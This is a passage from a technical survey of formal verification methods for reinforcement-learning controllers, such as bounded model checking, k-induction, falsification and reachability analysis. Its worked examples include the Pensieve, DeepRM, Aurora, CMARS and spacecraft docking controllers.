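is still an upper bound. With β = 0 the assumption has no effect and the bound is 7. With β = 1, b cancels out, leaving 4 − 5a. The value of α now matters because the verifier needs a lower bound on a. With α = 1, it replaces a with x + 2y + 1, which can be as low as −2, and the bound becomes 14. With α = 0, it uses a ≥ 0, and the bound is 4, the true maximum.

Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust them by trial and improvement and stop at any time. A poor choice only makes the bound less precise. Graphics processors handle this kind of calculation well and can process many cases at once. Wang and colleagues proved that their method always reaches an answer if it is allowed to run until it has split every unsettled ReLU.

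On 100 queries about a network that classifies small photographs, an older branch-and-bound verifier that solves a full linear program for each case took an average of 2,368 seconds and failed to finish 36% of the queries within an hour. The newer verifier took an average of 118 seconds and failed on 3%, even though it examined about 200 times as many cases. Some of this advantage came from hardware, since the older verifier ran on ordinary processors.

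The two approaches have become more similar. Marabou calculates CROWN-style bounds during its search, while alpha-beta-CROWN splits ReLUs into cases as an SMT solver does. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's competition, and Marabou came second in 2023, when it was the highest-ranked verifier that did not use graphics processors. Marzari and colleagues list both as directly applicable to trained controllers, but only for single decisions. Neither models how the environment responds.

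### Linking copies of the network

*Bounded model checking* extends the search to sequences of decisions. It fixes the length of a run at k states and turns the whole run into one query. Kazak and colleagues introduced this technique for reward-trained controllers. With s₁, …, sₖ for the states, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the query for a safety requirement is

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

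For a liveness requirement, the last part changes:

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ) ∧ (sₖ = s₁ ∨ … ∨ sₖ = sₖ₋₁).

The final bracket closes the loop.

Solvers such as Marabou accept one network per query, so whiRL combines k copies of the controller, side by side, into one larger network. Each copy receives one state of the run. Condition P contains the initial condition and the transitions, and condition Q requires that some state is bad or that none is good. The transitions depend on the controller's actions, so P must also refer to the outputs of the copies, which Marabou allows.

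Eliyahu and colleagues demonstrate this with the toy network. Its environment raises both inputs after a positive output and lowers them otherwise, by at most 1/2 each time. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs at step i and oᵢ is the output, the constraints are as follows:

- all xᵢ and yᵢ lie between −1 and 1;
- if oᵢ > 0, then xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ ≤ xᵢ + 1/2 and yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ ≤ yᵢ + 1/2;
- if oᵢ ≤ 0, then xᵢ − 1/2 ≤ xᵢ₊₁ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ − 1/2 ≤ yᵢ₊₁ ≤ yᵢ.

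Their query checks whether the output can reach 10 within three steps. This doesn't need three copies of the network, because the output never exceeds 4 for any input and so can't reach 10 in a run of any length.

Several copies become necessary when the starting states are restricted. Suppose every run begins at (1, 1), and the output must stay below 3. The output at the start is −18, so a query with k = 1 finds no violation. Queries with k = 2 and k = 3 also return UNSAT. Two steps can lower each input by at most 1 in total, so both inputs are still at least 0 and a is at least 1. The output is then at most 0, by the three cases worked out above. With k = 4, a violation exists:

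| Step | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 4 |

An UNSAT answer for one value of k therefore does not rule out counterexamples in longer runs. Proofs for runs of any length need additional techniques, which a later section covers. Kazak and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and increasing it as time allows. They often found counterexamples with k = 2.

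### What each additional step costs

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. With k copies of the network there are kn ReLUs, so the maximum rises to 2ᵏⁿ. For the toy network, checking four steps instead of one raises the maximum from 16 combinations to 65,536.

Actual times grow more slowly than this, but still quickly. Eliyahu and colleagues searched for loops in which Aurora, the congestion controller, never lowers its rate despite heavy loss. The queries took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. For k = 9 and 10, they had not finished after 24 hours.

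The overlap between successive states makes such queries easier. Aurora's 30 inputs consist of ten entries of three numbers each. Each state keeps nine of the previous state's entries and adds one, so a run of eight states contains only 17 different entries, or 51 numbers, whereas eight unrelated states would contain 240.

A loop restricts the history even more. If Aurora alternates forever between two states, its history must alternate too, in the form p, q, p, q and so on. The solver then needs to find only two entries, or six numbers. Longer loops leave more possibilities open, since the solver must find one entry for each state in the loop.

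Kazak and colleagues also suggested reusing work from the query for one value of k when solving the query for the next. In 2019 they knew of no one who had done this for neural networks.

### Counterexamples that cannot happen

The toy network can also violate a liveness requirement. Suppose any state may be initial, and the requirement is that the output eventually stops being positive. At (−3/11, −4/11) the output is 4, so the environment may raise both inputs by any amount from 0 to 1/2. If it raises them by 0, the state does not change. This closes a loop with k = 2, and the output stays at 4 forever.

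Whether this is a real fault depends on the environment. Suppose a positive output in the actual system always raises both inputs by at least 1/10, but the engineer left this lower limit out of the transition relation. The loop is then spurious. If both inputs rise by exactly 1/10 each time, the outputs are 4, 2 and 0, and the requirement is met at the third step. After the engineer adds the lower limit, the solver can't find any loop of positive outputs, because inputs that rise at every step never return to an earlier value.

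Leaving out the limit made the model an over-approximation. Proofs remain valid because the model still contains every run of the real system, but it also allows runs that the real system does not, and this loop is one of them. An engineer must therefore check that every step of a counterexample could happen in the real system, and tighten the transition relation if any step could not. In Eliyahu and colleagues' original toy example, the transition relation describes the environment exactly, so all counterexamples are real.

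Bound propagation also uses over-approximations, but the verifier can correct these itself. The straight lines around a ReLU allow values that the network cannot produce, and splitting the ReLU into cases removes those values. The verifier can't correct a missing fact about the environment, because it cannot detect from the query that the fact is missing.

### Endless runs that never repeat a state

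A search for loops can also miss real violations. Suppose a positive output in the toy environment always raises both inputs, but possibly by a very small amount. A run could start at (−3/11, −4/11), with both inputs rising by 1/100, then 1/200, then 1/400, halving each time. However long the run continues, neither input rises by more than 1/50 in total. Near the starting point, the output falls by 20 for each unit that both inputs rise, so it never drops below 3.6.

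The output thus stays positive forever, which violates the requirement. But no state repeats, so the loop query returns UNSAT for every k.

Bounded liveness, which replaces the loop with a deadline, does find this behaviour, because for any k there is a run of k states with positive outputs. But such a run shows only that the output stays positive for k steps, and the engineer still has to judge whether it would stay positive after that.

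Loop queries work best when a system returns to the same states. Wu and colleagues report that researchers used Marabou to find infinite loops in a real robot navigation platform by asking whether the robot could always come back to some state within k steps.

### Searching with a simulator

*Falsification* looks for counterexamples without analysing the network's weights. It runs the controller in a simulator under different conditions and uses the results to choose which conditions to try next. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents such a method for robots.

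Their method gives each simulated run a score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. In one of their examples, a quadcopter must stay below 3 metres when its battery charge is below 30%. If b is the charge as a fraction and h the height in metres, the score at any moment is

max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

With a charge of 20%, a height of 2 metres scores 1 and a height of 3.5 metres scores −0.1. When a requirement has two parts that must both hold, its score is the lower of the two parts' scores. Finding a counterexample means finding conditions that score below zero.

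A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* estimates the score for untested conditions and the uncertainty of each estimate. The method then simulates the conditions with the lowest plausible score, so it tests both conditions that look dangerous and conditions about which little is known. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a separate model to each part of the requirement, because "max" and "min" create sharp corners that a single smooth model represents badly. On a simple test function, separate models found the minimum in about 5 steps in all 15 trials. A single model needed more than 35 steps and did not find the minimum in five trials.

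They also tested reward-trained controllers. For a simulated robot arm, they varied the target and the disturbances to the arm's position and velocity. They ran ten trials of 200 simulations each. Their method consistently found more counterexamples than random testing, which found none in three trials. In a task where a car must drive up a hill, the worst violation averaged −0.54 with their method and −0.04 with random testing.

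Falsification has two practical advantages over solving a query. It works with any network and any simulator, including one with complicated non-linear physics, because it needs only the results of the runs. The simulator has also produced every step of each counterexample, so no step can be an artefact of a loose transition relation, although the simulator itself may be wrong.

Like other kinds of testing, however, it cannot prove that there are no counterexamples. In the toy network, about 1 in 15 random inputs violates "always below 3", so even random testing would soon find a counterexample. Only about 1 in 1,570 violates "always below 3.99". A guided search should need fewer attempts, but it could still stop before finding one. The hand calculation needs the same three cases for both requirements.

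Ghosh and colleagues do offer a weaker guarantee. If the lowest plausible score is above zero for all conditions, the system is safe under all of them with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 95%. But this holds only if each part of the score varies smoothly, and the user must supply a limit on how sharply it can vary. Simulations alone cannot confirm that limit, and trained networks can respond abruptly, as the wireless controller CMARS did.

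## What the checks found in video streaming, job scheduling and congestion control

Most of the early evidence about real controllers came from two studies. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues used Verily to check Pensieve, the job scheduler DeepRM and the Internet congestion controller Custard. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check Pensieve and DeepRM again, along with Aurora, a later controller by the five researchers who designed Custard. One of the five, Michael Schapira, co-wrote both verification papers, so he was partly examining his own work.

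The two studies made 17 checks, and 11 produced a counterexample. Verily's checks ran on a laptop, and whiRL's ran on a single processor thread. Some counterexamples show clear mistakes, while others would be harmless in the running system.

### Pensieve

Kazak and colleagues checked two requirements for Pensieve, both about single decisions in which the right choice is clear. One, introduced in the first section, is that Pensieve should choose the lowest bitrate when the buffer is almost empty and recent chunks were of low resolution and arrived slowly. The other is that it should choose the highest quality for a video's last chunk when the buffer is well filled and all recent chunks were of the highest quality and arrived in less than four seconds each.

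The solver could not handle the product of throughput and download time, so Kazak and colleagues fixed the past download times in each query and let the throughputs vary within a range that was realistic for those times. They ran 160 of these queries for each requirement. A query took 40 seconds on average, and a full set took about 100 minutes.

Pensieve violated both requirements. In 55 of the counterexamples about the last chunk, it chose the lowest quality, though any quality below the highest would have been a violation. One counterexample is enough to show that a requirement fails, but UNSAT results for all 160 queries would have been only weak evidence that it holds, since 160 download histories are a tiny sample.

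The mistake with the last chunk is hard to justify, because the recent downloads show that the connection can carry the highest quality and there is no later chunk for which the player might need to save its buffer. The choice is also poor under Pensieve's own reward. One possible cause is that a 48-chunk training video contains only one decision about a last chunk, so the network gets little training on it. The viewer sees only four seconds of poor picture.

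Eliyahu and colleagues then checked whole short videos instead of single decisions. They found that, for every k from 2 to 8, Pensieve could stream everything after the first chunk at the lowest bitrate on connections that their formula counts as fast. Because the formula also admits some slow connections, these violations are weaker evidence than the last-chunk violation, in which all past chunks were of the highest quality.

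On very poor connections, whiRL found no run of 2 to 8 states in which Pensieve kept choosing bitrates above the lowest. The queries took from a few seconds for 2 states to about an hour for 8. This result doesn't conflict with the violation Verily found on poor connections, because Verily's requirement forbids even one wrong choice after any history of slow downloads. In whiRL's version, a violation occurs only if Pensieve keeps making the wrong choice in a run that begins just after the first chunk of a video.

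Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve fails on good connections but not on bad ones because of its reward. The reward penalises freezes heavily, so training quickly teaches the network to be cautious but gives it much less incentive to use spare capacity. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining Pensieve with a different reward.

### DeepRM

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepRM, a scheduler for a computing cluster with limited processor capacity and memory. Its input is a set of images showing which capacity is already booked over the next 20 time steps, what each of up to ten waiting jobs needs, and how many further jobs are in line. The images contain 4,460 numbers in total, but the network has only 20 hidden units. Its output is either one of the ten job slots or "wait". The network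 is trained to reduce the average *slowdown*, the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by the time the job itself takes.

Both verification studies used the same four requirements. The cluster has ten units of processor capacity and ten of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps.

| Cluster | Waiting jobs | DeepRM should | Verdict |
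|---|---|---|---|
| half in use | five small | schedule one | violated |
| empty | one large | schedule it | proved |
| fully in use | five small | wait | violated |
| fully in use | five large | wait | violated |

Each query took a few seconds. The run length is k = 2 in Kazak and colleagues' paper and k = 1 in Eliyahu and colleagues', but in both cases the query checks a single decision.

The verdicts in the table follow the 2019 paper. The 2021 paper says that whiRL proved requirement 1 and found counterexamples to the other three, but the number 1 is almost certainly a slip. The same sentence describes the proved requirement as the one about an empty cluster and a single large job, which is requirement 2 in the paper's list and the one that Verily had proved. Requirement 1 in that list is about the half-used cluster.

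The simulator that Mao and colleagues describe prevents DeepRM from overloading the machines, even in the two violations on a full cluster. Simulated time stops while DeepRM schedules jobs one at a time, and advances when DeepRM chooses to wait or picks a job that does not fit. A job that needs the whole cluster for 20 steps fits only if the entire 20-step window is free, so picking one on a busy cluster has the same effect as waiting. The two choices also lead to the same reward, so training gave DeepRM no reason to prefer waiting, the required choice.

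The effect of picking a small job depends on whether the cluster has room at later steps in the window. The simulator books a job at the earliest step where it fits, which may be in the future. If the cluster is full now but has room three steps ahead, picking a small job reserves that room. If there is no room anywhere in the window, the pick counts as waiting. Neither outcome overloads the cluster, and reserving one step for a short job is often sensible. On a real cluster, the result would depend on whether the software that receives DeepRM's decisions handles impossible requests the same way.

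The violation on the half-used cluster is more serious, because capacity sits idle while jobs that could use it wait. DeepRM sometimes holds back long jobs for a good reason, to leave room for short ones that might arrive soon. Mao and colleagues set the load to 110% of the cluster's capacity and found that DeepRM held back a job in 23.4% of time steps even though the job would have fitted. Almost all of these were long jobs. Jobs of one to three steps made up only about 0.5% of them, and the small jobs in the requirement last one step.

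This strategy also casts doubt on the requirement that DeepRM meets. If a large job occupies the whole cluster for 20 steps, a one-step job that arrives just after the large job starts will finish about 20 steps later, a slowdown of 20. When many short jobs are coming, a scheduler that aims for a low average slowdown may do better to keep the large job waiting, so a counterexample to this requirement would not necessarily have revealed a fault.

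The proof also covers slightly less than Eliyahu and colleagues claim in their 2021 paper. They conclude that DeepRM will schedule the large job, but their formula treats only the output "wait" as bad. With one job in line, nine of the ten slots are empty. If DeepRM picked one of them, no job would start, yet the formula would still hold. Kazak and colleagues word the requirement more strictly, saying that DeepRM should always schedule the job.

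None of the four situations involves jobs like those in Mao and colleagues' training workload, where each job needed 25% to 50% of one resource and 5% to 10% of the other, for at most 15 steps. The small jobs in the requirements need 10% of both resources, and the large ones need 100% of both for 20 steps. Both verification studies used DeepRM's released default settings. If those settings match the published workload, the counterexamples show how DeepRM treats unfamiliar jobs but reveal little about how it treats the jobs it was built for.

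Kazak and colleagues noticed another weakness in the images that DeepRM takes as input. Different jobs appear in different colours, so infinitely many inputs can describe the same half-used processor. The right decision does not depend on the colours, but some colour values made DeepRM decide badly even when everything else stayed the same. The solver could choose any value within the permitted range, perhaps including colours that the simulator never draws, so some of the counterexamples may be spurious. More generally, Kazak and colleagues recommend leaving inputs that are irrelevant to the decision out of the network.

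### Custard and Aurora

A congestion controller has to send fast enough to use the available capacity, but not so fast that packets queue up or get lost. Custard's inputs are its recent sending rates, the throughput, losses and changes in delay that resulted, and the rewards it received.

Kazak and colleagues checked whether Custard could get stuck at a low rate on a link it has to itself. They searched for a state in which the rate and delay have been constant, every packet has arrived, and the neural network's output leaves the rate unchanged. On such a link the next state would be identical, so Custard would stay at that rate forever. The query allowed any delay up to 100 milliseconds and practically any rate. The solver took about a minute and found no such state. It also found none when the sent and received rates could differ slightly.

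This rules out only a rate that stays exactly constant. Custard could still alternate between two low rates or keep slowing down. The search for a repeated state cannot detect a steady slowdown, because Custard's inputs include past sending rates and each state therefore differs from the last.

Aurora's inputs do not include the sending rate, so the same kind of search can detect a slowdown there. Eliyahu and colleagues checked four requirements, using the bounds on delay and loss given earlier:

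| Network | Aurora must not | Verdict | Run length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | hold its rate forever | no violation found | k up to 10 | seconds |
| excellent | hold or lower its rate forever | violated | k = 2 | seconds |
| heavy loss | hold or raise its rate even once | violated | k = 1 | seconds |
| heavy loss | hold or raise its rate forever | no violation found | k up to 8 | seconds to hours |

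On the excellent network, the counterexample shows Aurora lowering its rate again and again until it reaches the minimum, where it stays.

A loop with k = 2 is a single state that follows itself, so all ten entries for each statistic are equal. According to the first row of the table, no such state in the excellent range produces an output of exactly zero. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its inputs, so it cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero. Aurora's output is negative at the counterexample, so if both verdicts for excellent networks are correct, it must be negative for every perfectly steady history in that range, which means Aurora slows down in all of them.

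This also removes a doubt about whether the counterexample could occur, because the range includes the state with no change in delay. A quiet link can sustain that state, and Aurora slows down there too. The doubt arose because the transition relation does not connect Aurora's measure of rising delay to the delay itself, so the solver could have returned a loop in which the measure shows the delay rising at every step while the delay itself stays the same.

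Such a strong tendency is surprising in a controller that earned normal rewards in training. One possible explanation is that traffic in the training simulator is rarely steady for ten measurements in a row, and that small fluctuations are enough to make Aurora speed up again.

In the counterexample, Aurora holds its sending rate while the loss rate fluctuates and at least half the packets are getting lost. This single bad decision matters less if Aurora soon corrects it. The search for loops suggests that Aurora does not hold its rate indefinitely, but a loop with k = 8 contains at most seven different states, and an irregular pattern of losses might take much longer to repeat, or never repeat. The queries for k = 9 and 10 timed out, so the requirement remained open. Amir and colleagues later sought proofs for runs of any length on the same systems.

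### Altered networks and missing safeguards

Both papers warn readers to take their negative results "with a grain of salt". One reason is that the solver, Marabou, could not handle the original Custard and Aurora networks. These used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function that Marabou did not support at the time. Both teams replaced it with ReLU and trained new networks, which earned similar rewards.

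Two neural networks with similar rewards perform about equally well in the situations that training covers, but they may still behave differently in rare situations, where counterexamples are often found. The slowdown under excellent network conditions is therefore a proven fault of the ReLU version of Aurora, but the original would need testing to see whether it has the same fault.

Pensieve and DeepRM originally output a probability for each action. For whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues trained versions that always take the action with the highest value. Engineers often run controllers this way, but a controller that picks actions at random according to their probabilities behaves differently. Suppose Pensieve gives the lowest bitrate a probability of 50% at each of eight decisions. The deterministic version picks that bitrate all eight times, while the random version does so in only 1 of 256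 videos. Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness can help a controller escape bad patterns in this way.

Proofs do not apply to the random version either, because the formula that turns such a network's outputs into probabilities gives every action a probability above zero. A random controller will therefore sometimes take a forbidden action, even if a solver has proved that the action never has the highest value.

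The solver also checked the network without the software around it. Both papers mention that some of the systems already had "sanity checks" that override the network when it might choose badly, but they do not specify which systems or which rules. A counterexample might therefore describe a decision that never takes effect. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the transition relation so that the solver checks the whole system, but they did not do this in their experiments.

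The verdicts also depend on how long the networks trained and on what data. Both teams say they are not claiming that these systems could never meet the requirements. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated some of their checks at different points in training, which a later section covers.

### CMARS and requirements that compare two inputs

In their 2023 paper, Zangooei and colleagues checked whether their own controller, CMARS, met monotonicity and robustness requirements. CMARS divides the radio capacity of a mobile network among tenants, which are groups of users with their own service agreements. Its neural network has 19 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, and it gives a tenant one of 30 possible amounts of capacity.

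They checked three requirements:

- **Channel compensation.** If the tenant's radio signal gets worse, CMARS should not give it less capacity. CMARS met this requirement.
- **Multiplexing gain.** If other tenants need less, CMARS should not give this tenant less. CMARS violated it in a corner case that its training data did not include.
- **Robustness.** CMARS violated this requirement with the jump of 16 units out of 30 described earlier.

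The jump can be this large because CMARS computes a separate score for each of the 30 amounts and picks the amount with the highest score. The design doesn't force neighbouring amounts to have similar scores, so the two best candidates may be far apart. When their scores are almost equal, a tiny change in the input can switch the decision from one to the other.

Comparing two decisions requires the solver to know which output is the highest in each copy of the network. The specialised verifiers of the time did not accept the yes-or-no variables that Zangooei and colleagues needed for this, so they used Gurobi. For outputs x₁ to xₙ, none larger in size than M, they wrote

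m ≥ xᵢ for every i

m ≤ xᵢ + 2M(1 − qᵢ) for every i

q₁ + … + qₙ = 1, where each qᵢ is 0 or 1.

Exactly one q equals 1. For that output, the second line becomes m ≤ xᵢ, which together with the first line makes m equal to xᵢ and at least as large as every other output. For the other outputs, the second line has no effect because it allows a gap of 2M, and no two outputs can differ by more than that.

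The method worked only for very small networks. With 15 possible actions and two hidden layers of 32 units each, a query took 0.87 seconds on average, but with larger layers it took hours. Zangooei and colleagues also wrote requirements for Pensieve in the same paper but did not check them, so the paper's verification results cover only CMARS.

Their 2026 study removes the yes-or-no variables by splitting each requirement into many queries. For example, one requirement allows a small disturbance to change Pensieve's bitrate by at most two levels. If the original choice is 1440p, then 480p, 360p and 240p are forbidden for the disturbed input. The tool, diffRL, creates one query for each forbidden pair of choices, and each query fixes the winning output in both copies of the network. Pensieve's six bitrates give 12 such pairs, and the same tolerance for the 30 actions of CMARS would give 756.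 The requirement fails if and only if at least one forbidden pair is possible.

Zangooei and colleagues used Marabou, Gurobi and alpha-beta-CROWN on the same queries, with a limit of ten minutes for each, because one solver can sometimes settle a query that another cannot. A requirement is proved only if every query returns UNSAT, and a counterexample from any query disproves it. If there is no counterexample but at least one query remains unsettled, the requirement stays open. The study covered Pensieve, CMARS and Aurora over wide ranges of inputs. It found violations with practical consequences that would be hard to anticipate by hand, but some queries remained undecided.

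The 2026 paper criticises whiRL for checking only "point properties", meaning requirements about fixed inputs chosen by an expert. The criticism is fair for the Pensieve checks, which held some inputs constant, but less so for the Aurora checks, whose bounds cover infinitely many combinations of delay and loss.

Newer congestion controllers have also changed what there is to check. *CCLab* (2026), a survey, describes Orca, in which a trained network only periodically adjusts the sending window of an ordinary TCP connection, the standard way of sending data reliably over the Internet. According to the survey, Canopy builds on this line of work and includes formal verification in training, which aims to keep the controller stable on inputs its designers did not foresee.

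## Proving a requirement for runs of any length

Bounded model checking covers only the k steps in its query, and k can't be raised indefinitely. The loop queries about Aurora no longer finished at nine steps, but a congestion controller keeps making decisions for as long as a connection lasts. A proof for runs of any length needs a fact that a solver can check over a few steps and that also applies to all later steps.

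### k-induction

The method of *k-induction* drops the condition that a run must begin in an initial state. Amir and colleagues built it into whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL. For a liveness requirement, the solver searches for k successive states, none of them good:

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

The sequence of k successive states, none of them good, can start from any state and doesn't have to form a loop. An infinite run that never reached a good state would contain such a sequence, so an UNSAT answer proves that no such run exists. This also rules out runs that never repeat a state, which a search for loops misses. UNSAT also means that at least one of any k successive states must be good, which sets a deadline for reaching one.

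Suppose a positive output of the toy network always raises both inputs by at least 1/10, and the output must eventually stop being positive. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, so they can rise at most 20 times. At most 21 successive states can therefore have a positive output, and the query is UNSAT by k = 22, whatever the network computes. For this network, the longest sequence of positive outputs starts at (−1, −1), and both inputs rise by exactly 1/10 each time. The output is still 1 at the ninth state, (−0.2, −0.2), and falls to −1 at the tenth, so the query is SAT up to k = 9 and UNSAT from k = 10.

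The SAT answers in this example do not prove that the controller violates the requirement, because the run may reach a good state after the sequence ends, or the sequence may begin in a state that no real run reaches. Increasing k often resolves this, but if the model contains an unreachable loop of states that are not good, the query is SAT for every k even if the requirement holds.

For a safety requirement, the solver searches for k states that are not bad, followed by one that is:

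T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(sₖ) ∧ B(sₖ₊₁)

UNSAT means that a bad state can never come directly after k states that are not bad. A run could still have a bad state among its first k, so the proof also needs a *base case*, in which bounded model checking from the initial states rules that out.

Since nobody knows in advance whether a requirement holds, whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. A SAT answer from bounded model checking refutes the requirement, and an UNSAT answer from k-induction proves it. If neither happens, the tool adds one to k and repeats both checks, until it gets one of these answers or runs out of time.

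### Results for Aurora and Pensieve

The search for loops had not determined whether Aurora could hold or raise its rate forever despite heavy loss. Amir and colleagues settled this with k = 5, proving that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five successive decisions with low, steady delay and at least half the packets lost. The proof also covers irregular patterns of loss. The query took about four and a half hours on a six-core desktop computer.

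Their result for excellent network conditions is harder to interpret. They report a proof with k = 2, found within seconds, that Aurora eventually raises its rate, and the formula in their appendix requires a positive output. But Eliyahu and colleagues had found a counterexample in the same conditions, a state that follows itself, in which Aurora could lower its rate forever. Two copies of that state in a row satisfy the k-induction query, so the two results cannot both be true of the same neural network and requirement.

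Amir and colleagues say the earlier study formulated the requirement but could not verify it. That description fits a weaker requirement from the same study, that Aurora must not hold its rate exactly constant forever. If they proved the weaker requirement, the result has little practical value, because a rate that falls to the minimum satisfies it. They may also have checked a newly trained network.

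For Pensieve, k = 1 was enough, and the queries took about 20 minutes. In words, the requirement is that Pensieve should lower the resolution when the connection is poor, but the formula is much narrower. It covers only states in which the buffer holds exactly four seconds of video, the last chunk had the second-lowest bitrate, and all eight recorded downloads took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. That gives 111 download times, and for each, only the number of remaining chunks can vary. The solver proved that Pensieve does not choose the *highest* bitrate in these states. The proof does not rule out the second-highest, which such a connection could not carry either.

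### A spacecraft controller designed for k-induction

Some goals take dozens of decisions to reach, and a k-induction query covering the whole run would need a copy of the network for each decision. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a spacecraft makes progress towards its goal, instead of proving that it arrives. The small spacecraft has to dock with another one, and both move in a plane. The controller observes the spacecraft's position (x, y) relative to its target and its velocity in each direction. It then sets two thrusts of up to 1 newton to move the spacecraft, which has a mass of 12 kilograms. The goal is a square around the target with sides of 0.7 metres.

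The standard tool for such a proof is a *ranking function*, a quantity that has a lower limit and keeps falling by at least a fixed amount until the system reaches its goal. The distance to the target cannot serve as one by itself, because a craft may have to move away before it can turn round. The proof therefore requires that after k steps either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε. It uses the Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, which solvers handle more easily than the straight-line distance, and measures speed in the same way. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling until it was below zero, which is impossible, so the craft must start approaching the target at some point.

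An existing controller for this task, with two hidden layers of 256 units, failed the check. In many regions the solver found counterexamples for every k tried. In one of them, the craft starts about 0.7 metres from its target, almost at rest, drifts steadily away and turns back only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues then changed the training in four ways to make verification easier:

- The craft started at most 5 metres from the target instead of 150, and had to come within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.
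- The controller no longer received its total speed or the current speed limit as inputs, which made irregular paths less likely.
- The reward for approaching used the Manhattan distance, to match the requirement.
- The hidden layers shrank to 20 units each, with ReLU in place of the hyperbolic tangent.

From the same starting point, the new controller flew almost straight to the target. The solver proved the progress requirement for positions up to 25 metres away in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. Mandal and colleagues split this space into 71 regions to keep the queries manageable. The value of k ranged from 1 to 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds to verify, and the slowest took about 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest.

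This does not prove that the craft docks, because it could start approaching, stop short and drift away again. Mandal and colleagues stated the missing requirement, that a craft which has started to approach always gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps, but left its proof to future work. The argument also depends on the progress requirement holding at every state along a run, so it does not cover runs that leave the region they checked.

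### Invariants

An *invariant* is a condition J on states that meets two requirements for all states s and s′:

I(s) ⇒ J(s)

J(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ J(s′)

All initial states satisfy J, and no transition leads from a state that satisfies J to one that does not. Every state in every run therefore satisfies J. If J also excludes all bad states, the system is safe. A solver can check these conditions without following a long run, because each involves at most one step.

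A safety proof by k-induction with k = 1 is the special case in which J means "not bad". If that proof fails, an engineer can look for a stricter J instead of increasing k. Finding one is hard, and Amir and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve it in every case.

The tool automates part of the search for a condition. The engineer chooses the condition's form, such as a bound on certain inputs or on the output, and the tool finds the bound's value by binary search. It found the loss level above which Aurora always slows down in this way. On excellent networks, Aurora sometimes lowers its rate by mistake, and the tool finds a limit on how much it can do so in a single decision, to any precision the user chooses. This search takes seconds, but the paper does not give the limit.

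Both Aurora results are invariants only in a trivial sense. They hold for every state in the chosen range, so transitions can't break them, and neither search uses the transition relation. They don't cover the case where invariants are most valuable, which is when a controller would behave badly in some states but never reaches them.

The bounds showed that controllers with similar rewards had learned different rules for situations outside their training. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned rewards similar to the original's. In some copies, mistakes under heavy loss occurred only if the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest, while in others they depended on the absolute size of the ratios.

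For the job scheduler DeepRM, Amir and colleagues removed inputs from the query, which lets the solver give them any value. This makes the model an over-approximation, so the tool returns to the full query if a counterexample is spurious. By removing the inputs that describe how busy the cluster is, they proved within seconds that DeepRM always prefers scheduling the second job to waiting when all five places in the queue hold identical jobs.

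The proof shows that this version of DeepRM never waits in situations like the earlier counterexamples on a full cluster, so those were not rare corner cases. But the proof conflicts with the earlier finding that DeepRM may wait when half the cluster is free and five small jobs are in line. Amir and colleagues do not comment on this conflict. Their network has a queue of five places, so if the earlier one had DeepRM's original ten, the two studies checked different networks.

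### Following sets of states

*Reachability analysis* calculates an invariant instead of guessing one. It starts with the set of initial states, calculates a set that contains all their possible successors, and adds it to the first. It then repeats this for the enlarged set. If the set stops growing and contains no unsafe state, it is an invariant and the system is safe. If the set contains an unsafe state, the system may be unsafe, or the calculation may have included states that the system cannot reach. If the set keeps growing, the analysis covers only the steps calculated so far.

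The calculation can also run backwards, from the unsafe states to all states that could lead to them. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the forward direction suits a check from a known set of starting positions. The backward direction shows the states from which safety is guaranteed.

The sets can have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones, and the errors accumulate with each step. Suppose the state is a single number s that starts between −1 and 1, and the controller always adds −s/2, which halves it. After ten steps, the state is within 1/1024 of zero. An analysis that records only the range of the state and the range of the action loses track of which action goes with which state. It therefore allows any action between −1/2 and 1/2 in any state between −1 and 1, and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5 after one step. After ten steps, its range is about −58 to 58.

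The shape of the enclosure causes a similar error, known as the *wrapping effect*. If each step turns a square set of states by 45 degrees and the tool encloses the result in an upright box, the box's width grows by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, early tools for neural controllers enclosed the network's outputs in boxes and suffered badly from such errors. The tool Sherlock instead approximates the network by a polynomial, which preserves the connection between state and action. Later versions of another tool, Verisig, refined this approach. A third, NNV, supports several kinds of shape that fit the sets more closely than boxes do.

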